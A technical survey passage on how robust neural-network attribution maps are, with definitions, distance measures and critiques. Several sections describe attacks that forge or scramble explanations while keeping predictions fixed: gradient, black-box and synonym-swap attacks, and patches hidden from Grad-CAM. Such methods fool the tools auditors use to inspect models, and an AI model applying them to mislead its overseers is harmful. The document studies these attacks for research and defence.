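d(A(x), A(x̃)) ≤ K‖x − x̃‖ ≤ Kr

so the difference stays within η for any η ≥ Kr. With K = 3 and r = 0.1, the attribution can move by at most 0.3. The statement of this lemma in the 2024 paper has the inequality the wrong way round, which would guarantee every smaller bound as well, even 0. The paper's proof and Noppel's thesis have it right.

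The converse fails for the lender's model. Its gradient is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so two gradients never differ by more than √2 in the L2 norm. But for small t > 0, the inputs (1, 1 + t) and (1, 1 − t) are 2t apart and have different gradients. The ratio of the distance between the gradients to the distance between the inputs is about 71 for t = 0.01 and about 7,071 for t = 0.0001. It grows without limit as t shrinks, so no constant K bounds it for every t.

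However, K = 200 is enough around the single input (1, 1.01), because the nearest point where the gradient changes is about 0.007 away. Robustness around each input therefore does not imply robustness in general. Noppel describes a related problem, where a radius r that suits one input may be impossible at another.

If the input space is convex, a Lipschitz bound that holds within distance r of every input also holds at any distance. The straight line from x to x̃ can be divided into steps shorter than r, and the changes in attribution over these steps add up to at most K times the length of the line. By the same reasoning, if attributions are identical within r of every input, they are identical across the whole space. The argument does not work under the same-class restriction, because a class can occupy several separate regions.

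### Distances between attributions

Each notion also depends on the distance d. For two attributions a and b with n scores each, researchers commonly use these measures:

- *L2 distance* is the L2 norm of a − b.
- *Cosine similarity* is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It compares directions and ignores overall scale.
- *Spearman correlation* replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6 Σ_i D_i² / (n(n² − 1)), where D_i is the difference between the two ranks of feature i.
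- *Kendall correlation* takes every pair of features, subtracts the number of pairs that a and b order differently from the number they order alike, and divides by the number of pairs. A common variant adjusts the divisor for ties.
- *Top-k overlap* is the share of the k highest-scored features that a and b have in common.
- *SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares two images by brightness, contrast and structure.

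With means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, the formula for SSIM is

SSIM(a, b) = (2μ_a μ_b + C₁)(2σ_ab + C₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by almost zero. Software usually computes it in small windows and averages the results.

These measures can give opposite results. The first pair in the table below is (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), and the second is (1, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.3).

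| Measure | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.014 | 0.74 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9997 | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation | −0.5 | 1 |
| Kendall correlation (adjusted for ties) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |

In the first pair, a change of 0.01 in two scores puts a different feature on top, which greatly affects the rank measures but barely affects the L2 distance and cosine similarity. In the second pair, one feature drops from nearly all the weight to little more than the others, which doesn't affect the rank measures at all. A reader who only wants the main reason for a decision would probably care more about the first change, while one who wants to know whether one feature alone decided the case would probably care more about the second.

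The same attack can look severe in one paper and harmless in another that uses the same notion of robustness but a different distance. Rank correlations are also low for reasons unrelated to attacks. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

The choice of distance also affects which proofs hold. Noppel and Wressnegger assume that d is a metric, so it must satisfy the triangle inequality, which requires that the direct distance between two points never exceed the total distance through a third. One minus the cosine similarity violates this. For three vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance between neighbouring vectors is 0.29, but the distance between the first and last is 1. The proof of the bound Kr still works with such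 a distance, but the step-by-step extension to the whole input space does not.

### Shifts of a few pixels

Top-k overlap and rank correlations compare attributions pixel by pixel. If a map highlights a thin vertical line and the line moves one pixel to the right, the top-k overlap can drop to 0 even though a viewer sees practically the same map. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that penalising such small shifts makes attributions look more fragile than they are. They found that random noise can appear as strong an attack as a purpose-built one when measured by top-k overlap.

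Their remedy, called LENS, counts a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel nearby. Let S be the set of top-k pixels before the perturbation and T the set after it. N_w(S) contains every pixel in a square window of side 2w + 1 around some pixel in S. The two measures are

LENS precision = |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k

LENS recall = |T ∩ N_w(S)| / k

When w = 0, both measures equal top-k overlap, and increasing w never lowers them. For rank correlations, LENS averages the scores in each window and then ranks the averages.

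Kamath and Mittal also noticed that the top pixels often cluster in one part of an image that has several important parts. To spread the pixels out, their variant picks the highest-scored pixel, excludes the window around it, picks the highest remaining pixel, and continues until it has k pixels.

On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, two sets of small images, attacks on integrated gradients left a top-k overlap of about 40%, but LENS precision with w = 1 was above 90%. The next table gives results for random perturbations of ImageNet photographs, with an ordinarily trained ResNet50 and w = 3.

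| Method | Top-k overlap | LENS recall | LENS recall, spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The objection to top-k overlap is sound, but part of the improvement comes from the windows. Suppose two unrelated maps each scatter 1,000 top pixels at random over a 224 by 224 image. Their expected top-k overlap is 0.02. With w = 3, each window contains 49 pixels and the windows together cover about 63% of the image, so the expected LENS recall is about 0.63. A recall of 0.71 is therefore less impressive than it looks if the top pixels are scattered. Real maps tend to cluster their top pixels, which lowers this chance level. Spreading the pixels out raises it, because if no two of the 1,000 pixels lie within three pixels of each other, their windows cover at least about a third of the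 image and can cover nearly all of it.

Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, showing them a flower photograph with attribution maps from before and after a perturbation. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k overlap. However, they counted an answer for top-k overlap only if the participant preferred the original map. They counted it for LENS if the participant found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the perturbed map. Random answers could therefore easily have produced a similar majority.

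### Average case and worst case

A notion of robustness in Noppel's scheme either holds or fails, but researchers usually report a number. Noppel lists several options, such as the share of input pairs that satisfy the requirement, or how close the pairs come to satisfying it on average or in the worst case. Two common measures are maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution over perturbations up to a given size, and average sensitivity, the mean change over those perturbations.

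The average and maximum changes in the gradient can differ greatly. If each feature of the input (1, 1.01) to the lender's model is perturbed by a random amount between −0.006 and 0.006, only 1 perturbation in 72 flips the gradient, so the average L2 change is about 0.02, while the maximum is 1.41. An attacker who knows the model finds the flip immediately. The largest change over random samples is only a lower bound on the true maximum. An evaluator who tries 50 random perturbations misses the flip about half the time and then reports a maximum sensitivity of 0.

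*Playing the network backward* (2026), a paper on a game-theoretic attribution method, reports maximum and average sensitivity for several existing methods. The plain gradient has a maximum of 1.448 and an average of 1.072, integrated gradients has 1.203 and 0.947, and SmoothGrad has 0.735 and 0.600. The three methods rank in the same order on both measures, so the distinction doesn't affect the choice among them. It matters more for an attacker, who needs only one perturbation that works.

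### Taking the model's behaviour into account

Agarwal and Johnson's objection is that the usual Lipschitz ratio compares the change in the attribution only with the change in the input. Two similar inputs can activate different parts of a network even if it assigns them the same class, and the attribution should then differ too. They propose three ratios, all computed over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Relative input stability is

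RIS = max over x̃ of ‖(A(x) − A(x̃)) / A(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x̃) / x‖, ε_min)

where the divisions inside the norms are entry by entry and ε_min is a small positive number. Relative representation stability replaces the input in the denominator with the activations of a hidden layer. Relative output stability divides by the change in the logits instead. Despite the names, higher values mean less stable attributions.

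Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on credit, bail and income datasets, using 100 test points per dataset and 50 perturbations of each point. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable under the representation and output measures, beating the other methods by 12.7% on average. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the input measure, RIS, is at most a constant times the representation measure, where the constant depends on how strongly the network's first layers can amplify a change. In their experiments, this bound was on average 233% higher than the measured RIS.

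Percentage changes are unreliable when attribution scores are near zero. For example, the gradient of the lender's model at (1, 1.01) is (0, 1), so the numerator of RIS divides by zero. The floor ε_min applies only to the denominator and doesn't prevent this. An attribution with many tiny scores can therefore get a very high RIS because of features that hardly matter.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) count two inputs as similar only if the logits of the predicted class are also within a distance δ. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average L2 change in the attribution over such inputs. In one example, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies of an image, so numerical closeness was a poor guide to whether the network's outputs were similar.

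To find better neighbours, they trained a separate image generator for each input. They compared well-trained networks with versions whose training they had cut short. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the well-trained network had an accuracy of 83.9% and the other 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last on the well-trained network and fourth on the other, while the new measure ranked all methods in the same order on both.

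Kiourti and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that they are measuring the attribution method rather than the network. That is useful for comparing methods, but a doctor who reads maps from one particular network needs to know how stable those maps are, whatever the cause. Because the measure is an average, it is also of little use for judging robustness to attackers. The generator's printed training loss also reverses the definition, since it penalises images whose logit has fallen by less than δ and does not penalise larger falls.

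### Constant maps and class boundaries

A method that returns the same map for every input satisfies all twelve notions, with K = 0. The networks that Heo, Joo and Moon manipulated to show one fixed map would therefore do extremely well on a test of attribution robustness. But a constant attribution can also be correct, as it is for a linear score. The definitions compare attributions only with each other, so they cannot distinguish a constant map that is faithful to the model from one that is not.

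Class boundaries cause a different difficulty. Suppose a network labels one image "dog" and a nearly identical image "cat". One attribution explains the label "dog" and the other explains "cat", so a large difference between them may be correct. The attribution can jump in this way even when the logits are smooth. If the logits of two classes are x₁ and x₂, the logit of the predicted class is max(x₁, x₂), and its gradient jumps at the boundary although each logit has a constant gradient. The same function produces the same jump in the lender's model, but the decision there is "approve" on both sides, so an applicant could fairly call the explanation unstable.

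The same-class restriction solves this by excluding pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, follows this approach by default and returns "not a number" for relative input stability when the prediction changes. However, the restriction doesn't limit how much attributions change across the boundary. Even if they are identical throughout each class, they can differ by an arbitrarily large amount between two neighbouring inputs in different classes.

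### Attackers with conflicting demands

Whether a robustness notion can keep the same-class restriction depends on the attacker. The restricted notion is enough against a prediction-preserving attacker, who leaves the class unchanged. A dual attacker changes the class, so a defender who expects one needs a notion that also covers pairs from different classes.

But that stronger notion helps an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants the map to stay the same. To expose this attacker, Noppel and Wressnegger suggest the reverse requirement, that the attributions differ by at least some threshold τ whenever the classes differ:

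F(x) ≠ F(x̃) ⇒ d(A(x), A(x̃)) ≥ τ

If η < τ, attributions cannot differ by at most η for all inputs within r of each other and also by at least τ for all inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary. Two inputs that lie within r of each other on opposite sides of a boundary would have to meet both requirements.

Restricting the bounded difference to inputs of the same class removes the contradiction, because the two requirements then apply to different pairs. This is close to the ideal of Nielsen and colleagues, in which maps are insensitive to small perturbations but change clearly when an adversarial attack changes the decision. But the restriction helps an untargeted dual attacker, who now gets a different map automatically with every change of class. Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how far the demands of different attackers conflict.

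The threshold τ can be applied only when the original input is available. A clinic that receives a manipulated scan usually does not have the original, so it cannot measure how much the attribution has changed. It can only judge whether the attribution map looks plausible for the predicted class, and a map can look plausible even when it differs from the original scan's map by more than τ.

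## Small input changes that alter the attribution but not the prediction

The lender's model, max(x₁, x₂), is small enough to show the whole mechanism of a prediction-preserving attack. A ReLU network computes it exactly:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms sum to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ whenever x₁ is larger. As before, the gradient flips when the other rating becomes larger. It is (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00), but the output is exactly 1.00 at both inputs.

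Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) also flips. On the line from the baseline to (1.00, 0.99), x₁ is larger than x₂ at every point after the baseline, so the scores are (1.00, 0). On the line to (0.99, 1.00), x₂ is larger, so the scores are (0, 1.00). Each pair adds up to the output, as completeness requires, so checking the sum does not reveal the flip.

However, the size of the change depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the scores only go from (0.50, 0) to (0.48, 0.02), because x₂ is larger on only the last 2% of the second line. Averaging along a line reduces the effect of a change at its end, unless the whole line runs close to where the gradient jumps.

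### Curvature times distance

For a smooth network, one can calculate how far the gradient can turn. Let S be the score of the predicted class, and move from x to x + δ in a straight line. At the point x + tδ, the gradient changes at the rate H(x + tδ)δ, where H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²S/∂x_i∂x_j. Adding up these changes along the line gives

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt

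Multiplying a vector by H stretches it by at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. If this eigenvalue never exceeds κ on the line, then

‖∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x)‖₂ ≤ κ ‖δ‖₂

The change in the gradient is therefore at most the largest curvature times the distance, which is a Lipschitz bound with K = κ. So if an attack changes the gradient of a smooth network by 1.41 over a distance of 0.0141, the curvature must be at least 100 somewhere on the line between the original and perturbed inputs.

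The function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink, so it has no Hessian on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. A smooth version replaces ReLU(z) with

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

which approaches ReLU as β grows. The smoothed function x₂ + softplus_β(x₁ − x₂) has the gradient (p, 1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂))). Its Hessian is βp(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The eigenvalues are 0 and 2βp(1 − p), and the second one peaks at β/2 on the diagonal. The table compares the bound with the real change between the two inputs above, which are 0.0141 apart.

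| β | Score of x₁ before and after | Change in the gradient | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.41 | 7.07 |

The bound is almost exact at low curvature, but at β = 1,000 it is five times the largest possible change, since two gradients of this function never differ by more than 1.41. A high bound therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists.

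### Why the prediction stays the same

A small perturbation δ changes the output by about ∇S·δ and the gradient by about Hδ. If δ is perpendicular to the gradient, it leaves the output unchanged to first order but can still turn the gradient. On the diagonal of the smoothed example, the gradient is (0.5, 0.5). Raising both ratings together increases the output fastest but doesn't turn the gradient, because (1, 1) is the eigenvector of H with eigenvalue 0. Raising one rating and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order and turns the gradient as fast as possible. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker can choose among 150,527 independent directions perpendicular to the gradient.

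Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, analysed how the number of features affects the attack. Their simplest model is S = g(w·x), a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity g. If the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, each score changes by the fraction

ε × Σ_i |w_i| × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If the weights have a fixed L2 norm and are similar in size, the sum grows with the square root of the number of features. A perturbation too small to see in any one pixel can therefore have a large total effect on the attribution, as it can on a prediction.

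This model shows the role of dimension, but not how the map can change. Every feature's score changes by the same fraction, so a map scaled to a fixed total doesn't change. The direction that changes the scores most also changes the prediction most. Changing the relative scores requires at least two hidden units.

Ghorbani and colleagues also treat that case, with S = Σ_j v_j g(w_j·x) and orthogonal weight vectors w_j. The gradient is then a weighted sum of all the w_j, while the input direction that changes the gradient fastest is the single w_k with the largest |v_k g″(w_k·x)| × ‖w_k‖². If 100 hidden units contribute equally to the gradient, the two directions are 84 degrees apart.

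They also measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe the two kinds of fragility as potentially orthogonal. An angle near 90 degrees is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images are typically within about a degree of perpendicular. But the directions do differ, and that is all an attacker needs to change the attribution without changing the prediction.

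### The surface of constant output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) make the argument geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. An attacker who must keep the output at c can move only on the surface of inputs where S(x) = c. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point, so if moving a short distance along the surface changes the gradient's direction a lot, the surface must bend sharply.

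For max(x₁, x₂) and c = 1, the surface is two straight lines that meet in a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) lie on different lines, each 0.01 from the corner. The perpendicular keeps the same direction along each line and turns by 90 degrees at the corner, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus with β = 100 rounds the corner into a bend with a radius of about 0.014.

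The theorem that Dombrowski and colleagues prove is about the gradient scaled to length 1, n(x), in a softplus network. If the gradient is never shorter than some positive constant in the neighbourhood, then for two points p and q on the surface

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| × d(p, q) ≤ βC × d(p, q)

Here λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path on the surface from p to q, and C depends on the network's weights. The proof first bounds the Hessian by β times a product of weight norms. It then uses this to bound the curvature of the surface, a step that involves dividing by the length of the gradient. Finally, it adds up the turning along the shortest path.

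That path can be much longer than the straight line between the points. Two images that look almost identical can be far apart on the surface, so the theorem allows their attributions to differ greatly. For a ReLU network, which corresponds to infinite β, the theorem gives no bound on this difference. The theorem shows that low curvature protects the gradient, but not how vulnerable any particular trained network is.

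### The attack as an optimisation problem

An untargeted attacker solves

maximise D(A(x), A(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and F(x + δ) = F(x)

where A is the attribution, D measures how much it has changed, and F is the predicted class. The obvious method is to differentiate D with respect to the input and move uphill. But A is already a first derivative, so this needs second derivatives, and in a ReLU network they are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist. An attacker at (1.00, 0.99) finds a completely flat landscape, although the flip is only 0.01 away.

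The attacker solves this by replacing each ReLU with softplus, following the derivatives of the smoothed network, and then testing the result on the original ReLU network. The choice of β is a compromise. With β = 100, the second derivative of the smoothed example at (1.00, 0.99) is about 20, which is large enough to guide the search. With β = 10,000, the function is so close to the original that the second derivative is practically zero again, while a very low β gives a network whose attributions no longer resemble those under attack. Dombrowski and colleagues raised β from 10 to 100 during the search, which gave slightly better results but wasn't essential.

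Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 steps per image. Each step moves every pixel by 0.5, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that increases D, and then clips the perturbation to the permitted size. They didn't enforce the condition on the class during the search. At the end, they chose the most changed attribution among the images that had kept their class. They used three versions of D:

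- The *top-k attack* lowers the total score of the k pixels that originally ranked highest.
- The *mass-centre attack* moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The *targeted attack* raises the total score inside a region that the attacker has chosen.

### Scrambled maps and chosen maps

In their main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They attacked the plain gradient, integrated gradients with 100 steps, and DeepLIFT. The attacks never changed the predicted class and hardly changed the confidence.

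For all three methods, randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 8 left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in the top 1,000. The top-k and mass-centre attacks changed the attributions far more than random noise of the same size, and were about equally effective as measured by overlap and rank correlation. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, which fits the calculation above with the baseline (0.5, 0).

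The overlap figure for noise overstates the change in the maps because, as Kamath and colleagues later argued, overlap counts a shift of one pixel as a complete loss. Ghorbani and colleagues note that noise altered small pockets of the maps and left their overall shape much the same. They found that the movement of the centre of mass matched the visible change best, and the mass-centre attack stood out by that measure. In one targeted example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the attribution had moved to a cloud above the truck.

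They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 features each, and found these images harder to attack. They take this as support for the argument about dimension. The result is suggestive, but the number of features wasn't the only difference between the experiments. They also used a different network for CIFAR-10, which they had built themselves and which reached 73% accuracy.

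Dombrowski and colleagues set a more demanding goal, which was to reproduce an entire map of the attacker's choice. For a target map t and a manipulated image x̃, they minimised

‖A(x̃) − t‖² + γ ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

by gradient descent, where g is the network's whole output vector and γ sets the balance between the two aims. The second term holds every class probability in place, a stricter condition than keeping the top class.

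They drew random pairs of ImageNet images, computed the attribution map of one image in each pair, and perturbed the other until its map matched. They did this on VGG-16 for 100 images with each of six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP, and pattern attribution, which uses patterns learned from data in the backward pass. Finding each perturbation took 500 to 1,500 steps.

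Every manipulated image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. A picture of a dog was given the attribution map of a cat under every method, and another image's map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The gradient attack also worked on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, so the weakness isn't specific to VGG-16.

The targeted result is more worrying for an auditor because a chosen map can look like a sensible explanation of a different image, whereas a scrambled map may at least look odd. LRP and guided backpropagation, which change the rules of the backward pass, gave no protection, even though the curvature theorem covers only the gradient.

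### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker without the weights can't compute these derivatives, but Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the outputs and attribution maps are enough for an attack. Their algorithm, AttaXAI, makes many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added, gets the system's output and attribution map for each, and computes a loss much like that of Dombrowski and colleagues. It then moves the image towards the copies with low losses and away from those with high losses, which approximates a gradient step.

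This search doesn't need softplus because averaging over noisy copies smooths the loss. Around (1.00, 0.99), noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each rating flips the attribution in about a quarter of the copies, so the average loss has a slope even though the loss at a single point is flat.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per image and tested 100 image pairs for each combination of network and method. They used VGG-16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and VGG-16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The predicted class stayed the same in every case. In many runs, the attack stopped making progress on the map after roughly 25,000 queries.

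The quality of the forged maps is harder to judge. The attack's loss doesn't limit the perturbation, which kept growing. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the error in the map fell by a third between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, from 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the measured distance from the original image more than tripled, from 0.010 to 0.033. If these maps sum to 1 over 224 by 224 pixels, as the size of the numbers suggests, the typical error per pixel (2.8 × 10⁻⁵) is larger than the average score (2.0 × 10⁻⁵). The forged map would then be a rough copy of the target, even if the two look alike. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues concede that a smaller error doesn't always make an attack more convincing.

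They conclude that the plain gradient is the least robust method and guided backpropagation the most robust. The plain gradient was the least robust on all four networks, but guided backpropagation was about as easy to manipulate on Inception-v3. The comparison also depends on the measure, since an error in squared scores tends to be larger for methods that concentrate their scores on a few pixels.

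This attack would work only if a service returned the scores of all classes and a complete attribution map for thousands of nearly identical images. A lender that sends each applicant two or three main reasons reveals much less.

### Attacks on text

Words can't change by 0.01, so an attacker on text has to swap them. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, attacked integrated gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered copies of the input. Their targets included DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two transformer models that they used to classify film reviews and news articles. They proceeded as follows:

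1. Delete each word in turn to find out how much the prediction depends on it.
2. Starting with the most important word, try up to 50 near-synonyms of the same part of speech.
3. Discard candidates that change the predicted class or move the meaning of the sentence too far, according to a model that compares sentences.
4. Keep the candidate whose attribution differs most from the original, and go on to the next word, up to half of the text.

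The attack lowered the rank correlation between the old and new attributions by more than 20% by changing fewer than 10% of the words on average, and further swaps lowered it more.

One of the two measures that guided the search, the average position of the words weighted by their scores, is unreliable. It divides by the sum of the scores, which can be close to zero when some are negative. For example, two words at positions 0 and 1 with scores of 0.50 and −0.49 have an average position of −49. If the second score changes to −0.51, the average jumps to 51. The other measure, the L2 distance, doesn't have this problem.

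Requiring only that the predicted class stay the same is also a weak condition for text. Sinha and colleagues turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick" by swapping three words. The model still classified the review as negative, but its confidence dropped from 0.98 to 0.57. Part of the change in the attribution may reflect this lower confidence. "Exasperating" is also a different word from "tedious", and a faithful attribution might well give it a different score. The image attacks of Dombrowski and colleagues are clearer evidence of fragility because they held the whole output nearly constant. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) continued the work on text attacks against language models.

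### Vision transformers in 2026

Most of the image experiments above used convolutional networks from before 2018. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) tested the convolutional ResNet-50 and a newer architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into patches and uses attention, a set of learned weights, to control how much each patch draws on the others. They trained both networks from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and searched for the perturbation of each image that most changed the gradient's direction, with a penalty for changing the output.

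The measure is the L2 distance between the two gradients, each scaled to length 1, minus the penalty, so it can't exceed 2. With ordinary training, it averaged 0.61 for ResNet-50 and 0.11 for the transformer. If the penalty is negligible, these values correspond to angles of about 35 and 6 degrees. Results varied considerably between images, with a spread of about 0.5 for ResNet-50.

The transformer's gradient was thus much more stable in this test, but the comparison has limits. The transformer was only 67% accurate, compared with 77% for ResNet-50, and a network that has learned less may also have a smoother output. Mehrpanah and colleagues also replaced the transformer's usual smooth nonlinearity with ReLUs.

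The search may have missed stronger attacks. Mehrpanah and colleagues differentiated log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives non-zero second derivatives even in a ReLU network, so there is no need to replace ReLU with softplus. In ResNet-50, however, those second derivatives come only from the final softmax. They contain no information about where the ReLUs switch on and off, and they shrink towards zero when the network is nearly certain. The true worst case for ResNet-50 could therefore be well above 0.61. The transformer's smooth attention layers have second derivatives of their own, which gave the search more information.

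People also use attention weights as attributions. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of these weights depends on how narrowly a layer can concentrate its attention. An attacker can change the weights more in a layer that can focus on a few patches than in one that must spread its attention evenly. Low input curvature doesn't necessarily protect the weights.

### The constant shift and the dispute over baselines

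Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed attributions without changing the model's output. They added the same vector m to every input and subtracted w·m from the bias of each first-layer unit with weights w. The two changes cancel, so the new network gives the same output for x + m as the old one gave for x, with the same gradient. They argue that the attribution should also stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

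Their first test used a network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. They shifted the pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. In a second test, m was a picture of a checkered box.

| Method | Same map after the shift by −1 | Same map after adding the checkered box |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No | No |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | No | No |
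| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Yes | No |
| LRP | No | No |
| Pattern attribution | Yes | Yes |

SmoothGrad passes the test only when the method whose maps it averages does. Kindermans and colleagues then chose m so that gradient times input would produce a hand-drawn cat for one particular digit. They calculated it directly as m_i = t_i / (∂S/∂x_i) − x_i, where t is the drawing. Even when they limited m to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible, a cat appeared in the maps of every method they tested in this way except pattern attribution.

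Suppose the lender subtracts 1 from both ratings and adjusts the model so that its predictions stay the same. The input (1.00, 0.99) becomes (0, −0.01). With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gave scores of (1.00, 0) before the shift and gives (0, 0) after it. The scores change because a zero now stands for a rating of 1, so the baseline represents someone with top ratings, who gets the same output as the applicant. Shifting the baseline with the data, to (−1, −1), restores the scores to (1.00, 0).

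A defender of integrated gradients can make the same reply to the checkered box and the cat. If a cat is added to every image in the dataset, an image without any signal is a faint cat, so a plain black image is the wrong baseline. Sarpong and Commey hold more generally that an attribution has meaning only relative to a stated reference and the method's other assumptions. On that view, Kindermans and colleagues got a different attribution because they had asked a different question.

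The reply is mathematically correct, since the scores depend only on x − x′ and the gradients between the two points, and neither changes when the baseline shifts with the input. It helps less if someone receives a finished heatmap and doesn't know how the data were prepared. Kindermans and colleagues add that a viewer would notice a cat in an image but might not recognise a similar manipulation of an audio or language model.

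Using the constant shift as an attack requires control over the data preparation and the first layer, which is far more access than an attacker needs to slightly change one input. Neural networks are invariant to a constant shift only after their biases have been adjusted, although Nielsen and colleagues describe them as invariant to it and list input invariance among the requirements for attributions. A fixed network can make a different prediction for a shifted input, and its attribution should then be free to change.

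### Patches that hide from Grad-CAM

*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) describes a test in which the correct attribution is known in advance. The attacker can change only a square patch in a corner of the image, covering 8.2% of its area, so the cause of any change in the prediction must lie inside the patch. This attack changes the prediction, unlike the others in this section, but it also bears on whether an attribution method can be trusted.

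Subramanya and colleagues added a second term to the attacker's loss to keep Grad-CAM from revealing the patch. This term is the share of the Grad-CAM map that falls on the patch, and they minimised both terms together over 750 steps. They tested the patches on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a VGG-19 network, using a random wrong class as the target for each image.

| Patch | Images classified as the target | Share of the Grad-CAM map on the patch |
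|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.26% |
| Hidden | 77.88% | 6.80% |

A uniform map would put 8.2% on the patch, so Grad-CAM gave slightly less than that share to the real cause of the prediction. The hidden patch failed on about a fifth of the images that an ordinary patch would have turned into the target class. When the attacker accepted any wrong class, the share of the map on the patch fell from 50.87% to 2.61%, and practically every image was still misclassified.

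One plausible explanation is that Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each cell depends on a large part of the image, so a patch in the corner can create evidence for the wrong class in cells far from it. The hidden patches also fooled a method that covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, although the attack hadn't targeted that method.

### Is the network at fault, or the method?

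Ghorbani and colleagues trace the problem to the network. The gradient correctly measures the output's sensitivity at one point, both before and after the attack, so a large difference in sensitivity between two nearly identical images is a property of the network. Baniecki and Biecek give the same explanation, and the curvature argument of Dombrowski and colleagues supports it. Subramanya and colleagues add that a perturbation may strengthen real evidence for the same class elsewhere in the image, in which case the new map would correctly highlight it.

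Noppel puts more of the blame on the attribution methods, whose output can be forged because they reduce a highly non-linear model to one score per feature. The hidden patches are good evidence for this view, because the cause of the wrong prediction was known and Grad-CAM missed it. But they are evidence against only Grad-CAM and the covering method, and we can infer little from them about the gradient.

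In the lender's example, the answer seems to depend on what the reader wants to know. The model max(x₁, x₂) approves anyone who does well on either rating, which is a reasonable policy. At both inputs, the gradient correctly shows which rating would change the output if it rose slightly. But an auditor wants to know what the approval was based on. At (1.00, 0.99), the applicant would still get the loan with an income rating of 0, so the score of (1, 0) was a poor answer to the auditor's question even before an attacker changed the input.

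The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, gives stable scores for the same network despite the kink, because it doesn't rely on the slope at a single point. It averages a feature's effect over the orders in which the features can be added. With missing ratings set to zero, adding income first raises the output by 1.00 and adding it second raises it by 0.01, so income gets 0.505 and neighbourhood 0.495. After the attack, the two scores swap, so each changes by only 0.01.

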